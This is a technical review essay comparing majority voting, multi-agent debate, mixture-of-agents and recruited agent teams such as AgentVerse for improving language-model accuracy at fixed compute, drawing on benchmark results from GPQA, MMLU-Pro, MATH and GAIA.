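If most of the benefit comes from the first few samples, a large vote is a poor use of compute. Loo (2025) makes this argument in *Reevaluating Self-Consistency Scaling in Multi-Agent Systems*, using two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Compared with a single chain of thought, 20 samples from the smaller model, Flash-Lite, raised accuracy by 0.4 points on HotpotQA and 1.6 points on MATH-500, while token use rose almost in proportion to the number of samples. In a revised version of the paper, Loo also argues that self-consistency has become "increasingly wasteful" as models have improved, and may even lower accuracy on problems that models already solve reliably.

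The evidence is limited. Loo tested Flash-Lite on only 250 questions, so a 0.4-point difference is one question and a 1.6-point difference is four. A second model, rather than a plain vote count, chose the consensus answer from the chains of thought, so any errors by that model count against the method. The stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, already scored 98% on MATH-500 with one chain. It reached 99.2% with three samples and 99.6% with fifteen, which removed four-fifths of its errors but added only 1.6 points. Loo acknowledges that the datasets may have been too easy to show meaningful differences.

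GPQA Diamond leaves more room for improvement, at least for models like the six that Komiyama and colleagues tested. But of those six, Qwen3-30B-Thinking had the highest single-answer score and gained the least from voting, which fits Loo's view.

Loo's finding that returns diminish is sound, and it agrees with the original advice to start with five or ten samples. It is a good reason to use a small vote or an adaptive rule. It would justify switching to debate only if debate used the remaining budget more effectively, and *Reasoning in Token Economies* found that debate used it less effectively.

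Another response is to get more out of each sample. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, also object to the compute that majority voting uses and its diminishing returns, and they use the model's internal confidence to filter out weak chains of thought. Others keep every chain but give confident ones more weight in the vote. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this in 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model. None beat a plain vote after correction for the number of comparisons. Weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

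## The case for letting agents read one another's answers

Voting counts only the final answer from each chain of thought and discards the reasoning. Advocates of debate and mixture-of-agents argue that the reasoning is the more valuable part. In the muon example, if five of nine chains omit time dilation and end in B, the vote returns B, even if the other four explain clearly why a fast muon lives longer. An agent that answered B could read one of those explanations, add the missing step and switch to C.

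Letting agents read one another's answers assumes that a model can recognise good reasoning more easily than it can produce it. In Komiyama and colleagues' five-answer test on GPQA Diamond, a perfect judge would have beaten the majority vote by 16 points. Training can teach a model to achieve some of that improvement. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to read several solutions and merge them. It beat majority voting on all four datasets tested, with especially large gains when few of the solutions agreed. Debate and mixture-of-agents attempt the same thing with prompts alone.

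### Debate, round by round

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the basic protocol:

1. Several copies of a model each answer the question independently.
2. A program copies the other agents' responses, including their reasoning, into each agent's conversation. The prompt asks the agent to use them as additional advice and give an updated answer.
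3. Each agent writes a new response, and the program repeats the exchange until the set number of rounds is over.

No agent has to defend a position, so this "debate" is closer to mutual review. In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent guesses a total of 225 gems, while the other correctly calculates 595, so a vote between them would be a tie. After reading the correct solution, the first agent fixes its number of rubies but still miscounts the emeralds, which gives 560. It reaches 595 one round later. The first revision corrects part of the error, but the second could be deference, since the agent just writes that it agrees with the other one.

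Du and colleagues got the first results with GPT-3.5, using three agents, two rounds and 100 problems per task. Debate scored 82% on arithmetic, compared with 69% for a vote among three answers and 67% for a single answer. On GSM8K the scores were 85%, 81% and 77%. Debate made at least twice as many calls as the vote, so these gains don't show that reading other agents' answers beats a larger vote. *Reasoning in Token Economies* later found that voting usually won when both had the same budget. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, debate raised accuracy from 64% to 71%, but Du and colleagues didn't compare it with a vote, although multiple-choice answers are easy to tally.

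In some debates, every agent was wrong at first and the group still reached the correct answer, which a vote among the first answers could never do. Other debates settled on a wrong answer, which the agents then confidently affirmed. The agents tended to agree with one another too easily, and prompts that encouraged them to trust their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers.

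### Merging answers in layers

Junlin Wang, who led two of the studies that favour voting, also led *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced mixture-of-agents. The method arranges models in layers. The models in the first layer, called proposers, answer the question independently. Each model in the next layer reads all the answers and writes its own improved answer, and so on, until a single model in the last layer merges the answers into one response. The merging prompt includes a warning that some of the answers may be biased or wrong, and an instruction to synthesise them critically instead of copying them.

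If *x*<sub>1</sub> is the question and *A*<sub>i,j</sub> is model *j* in layer *i*, the input to the next layer is

*x*<sub>i+1</sub> = ⊕<sub>j</sub> [*A*<sub>i,j</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>)] + *x*<sub>1</sub>,

where ⊕ places the layer's answers under the merging prompt and + joins two pieces of text. With *n* proposers and *l* layers, the system makes *n*(*l* − 1) + 1 calls.

The formula also shows why the context doesn't grow with each layer. A model reads only the question and the answers from the previous layer. A debating agent keeps the whole conversation, so each round adds another full set of answers. Suppose there are four agents, the question has 200 tokens and each answer has 500. In the second round or layer, an agent in either system reads about 2,200 tokens. By the fourth, the debater reads about 6,200, while the mixture-of-agents model still reads about 2,200. But if every model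 in a layer drops a correct idea, later layers can't retrieve it from earlier answers.

The first tests were mostly of open-ended writing. Six open-weight models in three layers scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4-based judge compares responses with GPT-4's, while GPT-4o scored 57.5%. The researchers also ran a small test on MATH, in which all six models served as proposers and only the final model changed:

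| Final model | Alone | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM 8x22B | 54.4% | 57.4% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 45.6% | 58.4% | 57.8% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 28.2% | 53.4% | 55.6% |

Mixtral's accuracy almost doubles, but mostly because it can read stronger models' answers. The best merged score is only 4 points above WizardLM's own score, and the test doesn't compare merging with voting.

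Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* that merging six samples from the best single model usually works better than merging answers from different models, because weaker models lower the quality of the answers being merged. Wang and colleagues had thought that mixing different models was important. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the single-model version scored 65.7% and the mixed version 59.1%. The single-model version beat the best model alone by about 3 points on knowledge and code questions, but by only 0.2 points on MATH.

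### Four methods on the same 1,000 questions

The strongest evidence for letting agents read one another's answers comes from *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, University of Göttingen, 2026). The study compared self-consistency, debate, mixture-of-agents and self-refinement (in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer) across 34 configurations. It used Llama 3.1 70B for every role and 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The largest budgets were about 20 times the estimated running time of a single chain of thought. The table gives each method's best result.

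| Method | Best setting | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | One sample | 64.3% | – |
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 68.7% | 4.4 |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% | 5.7 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 71.4% | 7.1 |

Self-refinement always scored below a single chain of thought, despite using more compute. A second attempt alone therefore does not explain the other gains.

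Voting levelled off at around ten samples, while mixture-of-agents kept improving up to the largest setting in the table. But most of its gain came early. With three proposers and two layers, it used only four calls and scored 70.1%, 1.4 points above the best voting result and slightly above the best debate result. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend self-consistency for budgets of up to about three single calls.

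### Where to add calls

They advise adding agents to a debate before adding rounds. Accuracy rose with the number of agents up to four, then fell. Extra rounds lowered accuracy with two agents and made no noticeable difference with more. Extra rounds sometimes helped on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the best debate always had two rounds.

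The recommended setup for mixture-of-agents has one more proposer than layers. The settings with three proposers and two layers, four and three, and five and four were all on the Pareto front. Adding only proposers or only layers beyond these points tended to reduce accuracy. In each of two further tests, two of the three settings were again on the front. The rule is a reasonable starting point, but it is based on a few settings with similar scores. The smallest and largest of the three differ by only 13 correct answers out of 1,000 questions.

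The quality of the proposers matters more than that of the final model. With five proposers and four layers, an 8B model merging the answers of 70B proposers scored 69.6%. When the roles were reversed, a 70B model merging the answers of 8B proposers scored 52.9%, about 11 points less than it scores without seeing other answers. This drop seriously undermines the view that a good reader can pick out sound reasoning. It also conflicts with the original mixture-of-agents paper's claim that models write better answers after seeing those of other models, even weaker ones.

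### Gains on easy and hard questions

To measure difficulty, Wunderlich and colleagues had the 70B model answer each question 20 times. They called a question easy if the model answered it correctly in more than 75% of attempts, hard if in fewer than 25%, and medium otherwise. They then averaged accuracy over the configurations in each range of compute.

| Compute, relative to one chain | Easy | Medium | Hard |
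|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 94.4% | 53.0% | 8.4% |
| 1–5× | 95.6% | 58.6% | 13.6% |
| 5–10× | 95.4% | 60.4% | 14.7% |
| 10–15× | 96.0% | 62.1% | 14.2% |
| 15–20× | 96.6% | 61.5% | 17.4% |

Accuracy rises from the first row to the last by 2.2 points on easy questions, 8.5 on medium ones and 9.0 on hard ones. Getting more than half of the gain on medium and hard questions takes less than five times the compute of a single chain.

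Reading should have its clearest advantage over voting when questions are hard. The model's own success rate on these questions is below the roughly 11% expected from guessing, so a popular wrong answer will often win a vote. But the table can't show whether reading produced the gain, because it averages all the methods, including voting, instead of reporting each one separately.

### How firm the lead is

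With 1,000 questions, each accuracy has a 95% interval of about 3 points either way. Under Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead over voting is just short of significant. If the correlation between the methods' answers is 0.8, higher than the rule assumes, the lead needed for significance drops to 1.8 points, and mixture-of-agents' lead is significant. Debate's 1.3-point lead over voting is not significant in either case.

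Each figure is also the best result from several settings. Debate and mixture-of-agents had more settings to adjust than voting, so their best results may owe more to luck. However, mixture-of-agents was consistently closer to the Pareto front than voting across its settings, and luck is less likely to explain that pattern than a single high score.

Using a Llama model may also have made reading look better, relative to voting, than it would with other models. Voting did poorly with the closely related Llama-3.3-70B in both MASLab and *Think Deep, Think Fast*.

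None of the Göttingen models were reasoning models. With reasoning models, *Think Deep, Think Fast* found that voting consistently beat mixture-of-agents. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found a small advantage for debate with the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B. Debate raised accuracy on difficult MMLU questions from 86% in the first round to 90%, while agents that revised alone reached 87%. A single agent scored 85% and used less than a fourteenth of the tokens.

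### From MMLU-Pro to GPQA Diamond

MMLU-Pro (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is broader than GPQA and generally easier. It has 12,032 questions in 14 fields, including law, history and psychology, mostly with ten options each. Many of the questions came from existing exams and websites, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote most of the wrong options, whereas specialists wrote GPQA from scratch.

*Beyond Solo and Consistency* reports results on both sets for the same three models. Mistral Small 3.2 scored 57% on MMLU-Pro and 45% on GPQA Diamond, and GPT-4.1 nano scored 42% and 39%. Grok 4.1, without its reasoning mode, scored 57% on both. Guessing scores higher on GPQA because it has fewer options per question, so Grok's equal scores mean GPQA was harder for it as well.

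The same study compared voting with a three-round debate among agents, one from each model, on 100 questions from each set. Compute figures are relative to that debate.

| Method | GPQA Diamond | Cost | MMLU-Pro | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate among all three models | 67.5% | 100% | 63.7% | 100% |
| Vote over all three models | 62.7% | 57% | 66.2% | 79% |
| Vote over Grok's answers | 63.3% | 91% | 61.0% | 77% |
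| Grok reconsiders its own answer | 65.8% | 33% | 58.8% | 33% |

On GPQA, debate beat a Grok vote of similar cost by about 4 points, which gives some support to the view that reading other agents' answers helps on hard science questions. But with only 100 questions, the standard error is more than 4 points, and debate and the three-model vote swapped places on MMLU-Pro. Grok also came within 2 points of debate on GPQA, at a third of the cost, by reconsidering its own answer without reading any others. Much of debate's gain on GPQA could therefore come from revision itself, although self-refinement did badly in the Göttingen tests.

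The paper's main proposal is a small trained network that decides which earlier answers each agent should read. It scored 68.7% on GPQA and 66.3% on MMLU-Pro. The paper's claim that this "ends the debate on whether MAD [multi-agent debate] is valuable" is far too strong, because the lead over the three-model vote on MMLU-Pro is less than 0.2 points. Another 2026 study with matched budgets, *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, because its wins and losses on individual questions largely cancelled out. This fits the theoretical argument that reading one another's answers doesn't change the agents' expected accuracy.

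### When debate helps, by difficulty and model strength

Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, varied problem difficulty and model strength. Each method could generate up to 16 answers per problem. Debate could use two agents for eight rounds, four agents for four rounds, or eight agents for two rounds, and it stopped early if all the agents agreed. The AIME column combines two years of the competition.

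| Model | MATH-500: vote | 2 agents × 8 rounds | 4 × 4 | 8 × 2 | AIME: vote | AIME: best debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 51.5% | 52.9% | 59.1% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1% | 69.2% | 71.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 76.0% | 78.1% | 80.2% | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.1% | 78.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% | 20.6% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 77.2% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 16.7% | 13.3% |

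On MATH-500, voting did best with all of these models. Debate improved with more agents and fewer rounds, as the Göttingen advice suggests, but those changes also make it more like a vote.

On AIME, which is much harder, debate scored higher than voting with the three smallest models and lower with the larger ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that debate helps most when a weak model faces a very hard problem. They reason that the samples then disagree so much that a vote can't find the rare correct answer, while agents that read it may recognise it. If this carries over to science, debate should be most useful for weak models on GPQA. But the evidence is thin, because no gap between voting and the best debate is larger than two AIME problems, each worth 1.7 points.

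Debates among four agents provide direct evidence that reading one another's answers corrects mistakes. When only one agent was right at first, the debate still ended with the correct answer 64% of the time, whereas a vote among the same four first answers would usually have failed. Yet with Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, four agents debating for four rounds scored 71.3%, while a vote over 16 independent answers scored 72.1%. After the first four answers, generating twelve more independently helped at least as much as three rounds of reading and revision.

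## The case for recruited teams that work in loops

In a debate, every agent has the same job, and the exchange usually ends after a set number of rounds, whether or not the answer is right. Advocates of recruited teams want to use compute more selectively. They argue that the model should choose roles to fit each question, since enzyme kinetics and neutrino masses require different knowledge. A reviewer who looks for errors may catch one that a second solver would repeat. An evaluator that can send work back directs more compute to questions where the answer still looks wrong. Adaptive voting also uses more compute on unsettled questions, but it relies on how often the answers agree, so it can miss a mistake that several chains of thought share.

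### The four stages of AgentVerse

Chen, Su and colleagues (2023), in *AgentVerse*, modelled their system on the way human groups solve problems. One loop turn has four stages:

1. Recruitment: one call tells the model that it leads a group and asks it to list a fixed number of experts for the question. A program puts each description into the prompt of a separate agent.
2. Joint decision: the recruited agents discuss the question and settle on an answer, which takes most of the calls.
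3. Execution: the system carries out the decision, for example by running code or searching the web. A multiple-choice question leaves nothing to carry out, so this stage needs no call.
4. Evaluation: one call judges the result. In the mathematics tests, the prompt casts the model as an experienced teacher who marks the solution 1 or 0 and explains the mark.

If the evaluator accepts the answer, the loop ends. Otherwise, the evaluator's explanation goes back to the recruiter, which can replace some of the experts before the next turn. The printed recruitment prompts for mathematics and code have no field for the evaluator's comments, so it is unclear how much this feedback changed the teams in practice. All the agents in a team also ran on the same model, so a new role changed the prompt without adding knowledge that the model lacked.

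The agents can reach a joint decision through either of two structures. In the horizontal structure, they contribute in turn, and a further call may summarise their decision. Chen and colleagues used it for tasks that agents could divide among themselves. In the vertical structure, a solver proposes an answer and the other agents review it. The solver revises until every reviewer agrees or the rounds run out. This structure suits questions with a single answer, such as those in GPQA. Under the mathematics prompt, each reviewer must criticise the solution and then write a full solution, so a review can be about as long as an independent attempt.

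### One question through two loop turns

Here is another invented question, again much easier than the real ones. How many stereoisomers (forms with the same atoms and bonds but different arrangements in space) does 2,3-dibromobutane have?

- A: 2
- B: 3
- C: 4
- D: 8

Two of the carbon atoms can each be left-handed or right-handed, which suggests four forms. But the two halves of the molecule are identical, so left-right and right-left are the same form, and the answer is B. A team of one solver and two reviewers might proceed as follows:

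| Agent | First turn | Second turn | Calls per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Picks an organic chemist to solve, and a physical chemist and a bromine specialist to review | Replaces the bromine specialist with an expert on molecular symmetry | 1 |
| Solver | Multiplies two by two and answers C | Looks for duplicates, misses the one there is, and answers C | 1 |
| Reviewers | One agrees; the other asks which carbons matter | One agrees; the symmetry expert shows that two forms are identical | 2 |
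| Solver | Names the carbons and keeps C | Changes to B | 1 |
| Reviewers | Both agree | Both agree | 2 |
| Evaluator | Rejects C because nobody ruled out duplicates | Accepts B | 1 |

Each turn takes eight calls, so the question's two turns take 16, as many as a vote over 16 samples. Even if the reviewers work in parallel, the team needs 12 sequential steps, while the vote needs one.

More generally, with *r* reviewers and *k* criticism rounds that each lead to a revision, *L* loop turns take

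*L*[3 + *k*(*r* + 1)] calls.

With two reviewers and two rounds, each turn takes up to nine calls. Raising the limit from three turns to five, the change that helped AgentVerse most on GPQA Diamond, would increase the maximum from 27 calls to 45.

### How good the evaluator has to be

A simple model shows how much depends on the evaluator. Suppose that each turn produces a correct answer with probability *p*, independently of the turns before it. The evaluator accepts a correct answer with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*, and the loop continues until it accepts something. The final answer is then correct with probability

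*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If *a* and *b* are equal, this reduces to *p*, and the extra turns do not improve accuracy. If instead the team is right half the time, and the evaluator accepts 90% of correct answers and a third of wrong ones, the loop reaches 73% accuracy, the same as nine votes in the muon example. At eight calls per turn, it takes about 13 calls on average. If the evaluator accepts half of the wrong answers, accuracy drops to 64%.

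The loop has a bigger advantage on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. If the team is right only 30% of the time and most of its wrong answers are the same tempting option, a vote over many answers will almost always return that option. The loop with the stricter evaluator would still be right 54% of the time. This is the best argument for using a recruited team on GPQA, where the wrong options are tempting.

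But the evaluator is usually the same model as the solver, so it will often accept the solver's wrong answers. *b* is therefore likely to be highest on the questions where a vote fails. In the five-answer test by Komiyama and colleagues, having models judge their own answers to GPQA Diamond questions did not clearly beat a vote.

### The original results

Chen and colleagues compared a single chain of thought with two versions of AgentVerse. Both versions had a recruiter and an evaluator, but one used a single agent in the decision stage and the other used a full team. The scores are percentages.

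| Model and task | Chain of thought | One agent in the loop | Team in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, conversation | 81.6 | 81.1 | 85.1 |
| GPT-3.5, writing | 76.6 | 93.6 | 92.3 |
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 80.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 |
| GPT-3.5, code | 73.8 | 74.4 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4, conversation | 95.4 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| GPT-4, writing | 95.9 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.2 | 96.0 | 95.2 |
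| GPT-4, logic puzzles | 59.5 | 64.0 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4, code | 83.5 | 87.2 | 89.0 |

With GPT-3.5, the team did worse than one agent on writing and mathematics. Sometimes an agent abandoned a correct answer after another agent mistakenly criticized it, which accounted for roughly 10% of the errors in mathematics. More reviewers made mistaken criticism more likely, so the researchers recruited only two agents for mathematics and four for most other tasks. They didn't see this problem with GPT-4, but its team still scored slightly below its single agent on mathematics and no higher than a plain chain of thought.

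The largest gain came on a writing task with GPT-3.5, where the evaluator had outside help. The task was to use 20 given concepts in a paragraph, and a program identified the missing ones for the evaluator. On code with GPT-4, an extra agent wrote tests and the evaluator saw the results. In mathematics, the evaluator had only the solution to judge from, as it would on GPQA, and the loop added at most 2 points.

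The team also completed nine of ten tasks that required several tools, while a single tool-using agent completed three. In six of its seven failures, the single agent overlooked part of the request and stopped too early, an error that an evaluator with a checklist can catch. But the sample is small, and the researchers wrote and graded the tasks themselves. The study has no voting baseline and no comparison at equal compute, so it can't show that a team uses compute better than repeated sampling.

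### When the recruiter's list is malformed

A recruited team can also fail before any agent has tried the question. The recruiter must list exactly the required number of experts in a fixed format, or the program can't assemble the team. Huang and colleagues looked into this after AgentVerse scored unusually badly on MMLU-Pro with the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5. They sorted the 14-billion model's failures by cause:

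| Test | Wrong answer | Format error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 79.66% | 22.34% |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.11% | 52.89% |
| MATH | 42.56% | 57.44% |

These percentages are shares of the failures, not of all the questions. The GPQA row adds up to 102%, so at least one of its figures is wrong. The format figure is probably a misprint for 20.34%, since 79.66% and 20.34% match 94 and 24 out of 118 failures, which would mean an accuracy of 40%. If the printed 22.34% were right, the most plausible total would be 94 failures, which would mean an accuracy of 53%. That is hard to believe, because AgentVerse scored only 46% with the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B.

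If there were 24 format errors, the model got 80 of the other 174 questions right. At that rate on all 198 questions, its accuracy would have been 46% instead of 40%.

Engineers can reduce such errors by retrying failed calls, accepting looser formats or falling back on a default team. But a long pipeline is still more vulnerable to them than a vote. If 1% of outputs were malformed and any of them could stop the run, a 16-call pipeline would fail on about 15% of questions, while a vote over 16 samples would only lose an occasional sample.

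### A check on assistant tasks

Multiple-choice questions may understate how well recruited teams perform, since these questions offer little work to divide. Huang and colleagues also tested the methods on 165 GAIA tasks, which usually require tools such as web search. The token counts are averages per task.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Tokens | GPT-4.1-mini | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain call | 16.97% | 589 | 13.94% | 638 |
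| Self-consistency | 16.97% | 4,585 | 15.15% | 4,041 |
| Debate | 24.85% | 5,402 | 17.58% | 5,992 |
| AgentVerse | 19.39% | 7,072 | 19.39% | 8,627 |

With GPT-4.1, AgentVerse completed four more tasks than self-consistency and nine fewer than debate, while using more tokens than either. With GPT-4.1-mini, it came first, but it completed only three more tasks than debate and used 44% more tokens. Even the largest of these gaps, the nine tasks between AgentVerse and debate with GPT-4.1, is not significant under Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons. Debate's 13-task lead over self-consistency with GPT-4.1 is significant under the same rule.

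None of these methods had tools. A simple agent that alternated between reasoning and using tools scored 46.06% on GAIA with GPT-4.1, at 31,303 tokens per task. Access to missing information improved accuracy far more than discussion among agents that lacked it.

### Whether assigned roles help

The case for recruitment depends on the assumption that telling a model to be a particular expert improves its answers, or at least does no harm. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested roles in three-agent debates with 23 open-weight models, all but one with 35 billion parameters or fewer. They wrote 50 eccentric personas, including a Zen master who speaks in koans and a Soviet-era bureaucrat.

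To measure how different three personas were, the researchers turned each description into a vector using the model's internal representations. They took the determinant of the table of similarities between the vectors. For two personas with similarity *c*, the determinant is 1 − *c*², which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. For each model, the researchers ranked all 19,600 possible trios by this measure and tested 11, ranging from the most alike to the most different.

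The trios with the most similar personas lowered accuracy the most, by 4.3 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on common-sense questions compared with the same debate without personas. More varied trios scored about the same as the similar ones or slightly better, regaining 2.9 points on MMLU, but on average they still scored below the debate without personas. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that playing any role uses capacity that a small model needs for the question, and that similar roles push agents towards the same mistakes, which a vote can't remove.

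This matters for a recruiter, which could easily pick three nearly identical chemists for a narrow chemistry question. But the researchers didn't test subject experts chosen for each question, and they didn't run the personas on GPQA. The penalty also shrank as models became more capable. With the largest model, Llama-4-Scout, the most varied team beat a vote over the same number of answers by 87% to 83% on MMLU and by 91% to 89% on common-sense questions. Those leads are only four questions and two questions, so they are only weak evidence that larger models can use roles well.

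### When coordination pays at a fixed budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents and teams much more broadly, across 260 combinations of task set, model and team structure, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks are agentic, meaning they require three things that GPQA doesn't: acting in several steps, gathering information the agent can't see at the start, and adjusting to the results.

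The study includes teams of peers who debate, teams with an orchestrator that assigns and checks work, and a hybrid of the two. It also includes independent agents, but a program joins their outputs without a vote, so the study has no equivalent of self-consistency. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Change | Worst team's change |
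|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% | −70% |

Over all tasks and team structures, the average change was −0.3%. Teams did well on financial analysis because the work splits naturally. One agent can read company filings while others study the news or the effect on operations, and an orchestrator combines their findings. Building an object in Minecraft means looking up a recipe, then moving the materials, then crafting the object. The orchestrator gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory, and the messages used compute that a single agent would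 have spent on the task.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but its statistical support is weaker than that. Teams do better on tasks where single agents do better, and that result survives their strictest checks, but the evidence that extra agents help less as single-agent success rises is only suggestive after correction for multiple comparisons. The table also includes exceptions, as the best team gained on office work, where single-agent success was well above the threshold, and barely gained on command-line work, where it was well below.

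The budgets may also not have been equal. According to the study, every system used the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt. But teams with an orchestrator succeeded almost exactly as often as single agents and had less than a third as many successes per token, which is impossible if both used the same total. The teams may have used extra tokens for coordination, in which case their results overstate how well they would do on an equal budget.

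Many GPQA questions are closer to the Minecraft tasks than to financial analysis, because each step of reasoning depends on the one before. The models in the MASLab comparison also scored between 45% and 53% on GPQA with a single call, at or above the proposed threshold. Both points suggest that dividing the work would bring modest gains at best, although a reviewer that spots a mistake can still help a GPQA team even when the work can't be divided.

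## Whether reading other answers adds anything to a vote

Debate usually beats a single call, but some of that gain may come from voting, since a vote over several answers often beats a single one even if no agent reads another's work. Comparing a nine-call debate among three agents with a vote over their three first answers tests whether the revisions helped. Comparing it with a vote over nine independent answers tests whether revision was a better use of the last six calls than fresh attempts, which it may not be even if the revisions helped.

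### The martingale argument

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give a mathematical reason to expect little from the exchange. Their argument has three premises, which are easiest to picture with urns of coloured balls:

1. Each agent has an urn with one colour for each possible answer. The share of a colour is the probability that the agent gives that answer.
2. In each round, the agent adds one ball for every answer it reads, including its own, in the colour of that answer.
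3. Before the round, the agent's share of the correct colour equals the average share among the agents it reads. This holds if the agents are identical and all read one another.

Suppose the urn holds *A* balls, a share *p* of them has the correct colour, and the agent reads *n* answers. On average, *np* of those answers are correct, so the expected new share is

(*Ap* + *np*)/(*A* + *n*) = *p*.

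A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. An agent's chance of being correct in a debate is a martingale, so individual debates may move towards or away from the truth, but the average chance stays the same no matter how many rounds follow.

The theorem covers a single agent, but a debate usually ends in a vote. In one example, five agents answer a question with two possible answers, and each agent's urn starts with six correct balls out of ten. A vote over their first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one exchange, each agent still has a 60% chance of being right on average, but a vote over the revised answers is right only 67.5% of the time, because the five urns have all shifted in the same direction. A vote over ten independent answers, which takes the same number of calls as the debate, is right 73.3% of the time if ties are broken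 at random.

The ranking of debate and a larger vote reverses if each agent starts with only four correct balls out of ten. The exchange then raises the vote's accuracy from 31.7% to 32.5%, while using ten independent answers lowers it to 26.7%. In this model, debate therefore beats a larger vote only when the agents tend to be wrong.

### What the experiments found

Choi and colleagues ran debates among five agents on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic and common sense, but not GPQA. They compared the debates with a vote over the five agents' first answers. The table gives average accuracy when every agent read all the other agents' answers.

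| Model | Single agent | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds | Vote over first answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.3% | 67.6% | 72.4% |

The vote scored higher than the debate with at most a third as many calls. With Qwen, though, its whole lead came from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. Excluding arithmetic, the debate scored 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama, the vote still led by 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded.

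The researchers also tracked the agents' average accuracy from round to round and describe it as essentially flat, as the theorem predicts. This fits most of the data, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% in round 1 to 40% in round 5. The published series also starts at round 1, while the paper's notation labels the independent answers round 0, so the series may omit the most important step, the first exchange of answers. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent scored 81% but the debating agents averaged 54% in round 1, so that exchange may have lowered accuracy a lot. On the five multiple-choice sets, which are closer to GPQA, single-agent and round 1 accuracy differ by no more than 2 points.

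Part of debate's earlier reputation may come from how answers were graded. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers with the rule from the original debate study, debate scored 75% on GSM8K and the vote scored 67%. When they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94% and debate scored 89%.

### Objections to the premises

Real agents read explanations, whereas the agents in the model only count answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a vote. In that proof, each response is evidence about an underlying idea. If at least one agent starts with a response that fits the true idea better than it fits any false one, the agents that read it move towards the truth. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026)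 makes a related change to the urn model by adding each agent's private critique of the discussion. Expected accuracy then rises if the critique tends to favour the truth, and the paper proposes training models to produce such critiques.

Without such training, the evidence for good judgement is mixed. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, controlled how many of the four peer answers shown to a GPT-4o agent were correct:

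| Correct peer answers | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

An agent that could reliably recognise the right answer would need to see it only once. These agents mostly chose answers according to how many other agents gave them, much as the urn model assumes. Debate may work better in mathematics, since a reader can check the steps. In the mathematics debates run by Yang and colleagues, groups that started with one correct agent out of four reached the right answer more than half the time.

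Prompting agents to put more weight on accuracy doesn't seem to help. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), a prompt that promised agents a reward for each correct answer did not significantly reduce switches from right to wrong answers, and in many cases such switches became more common.

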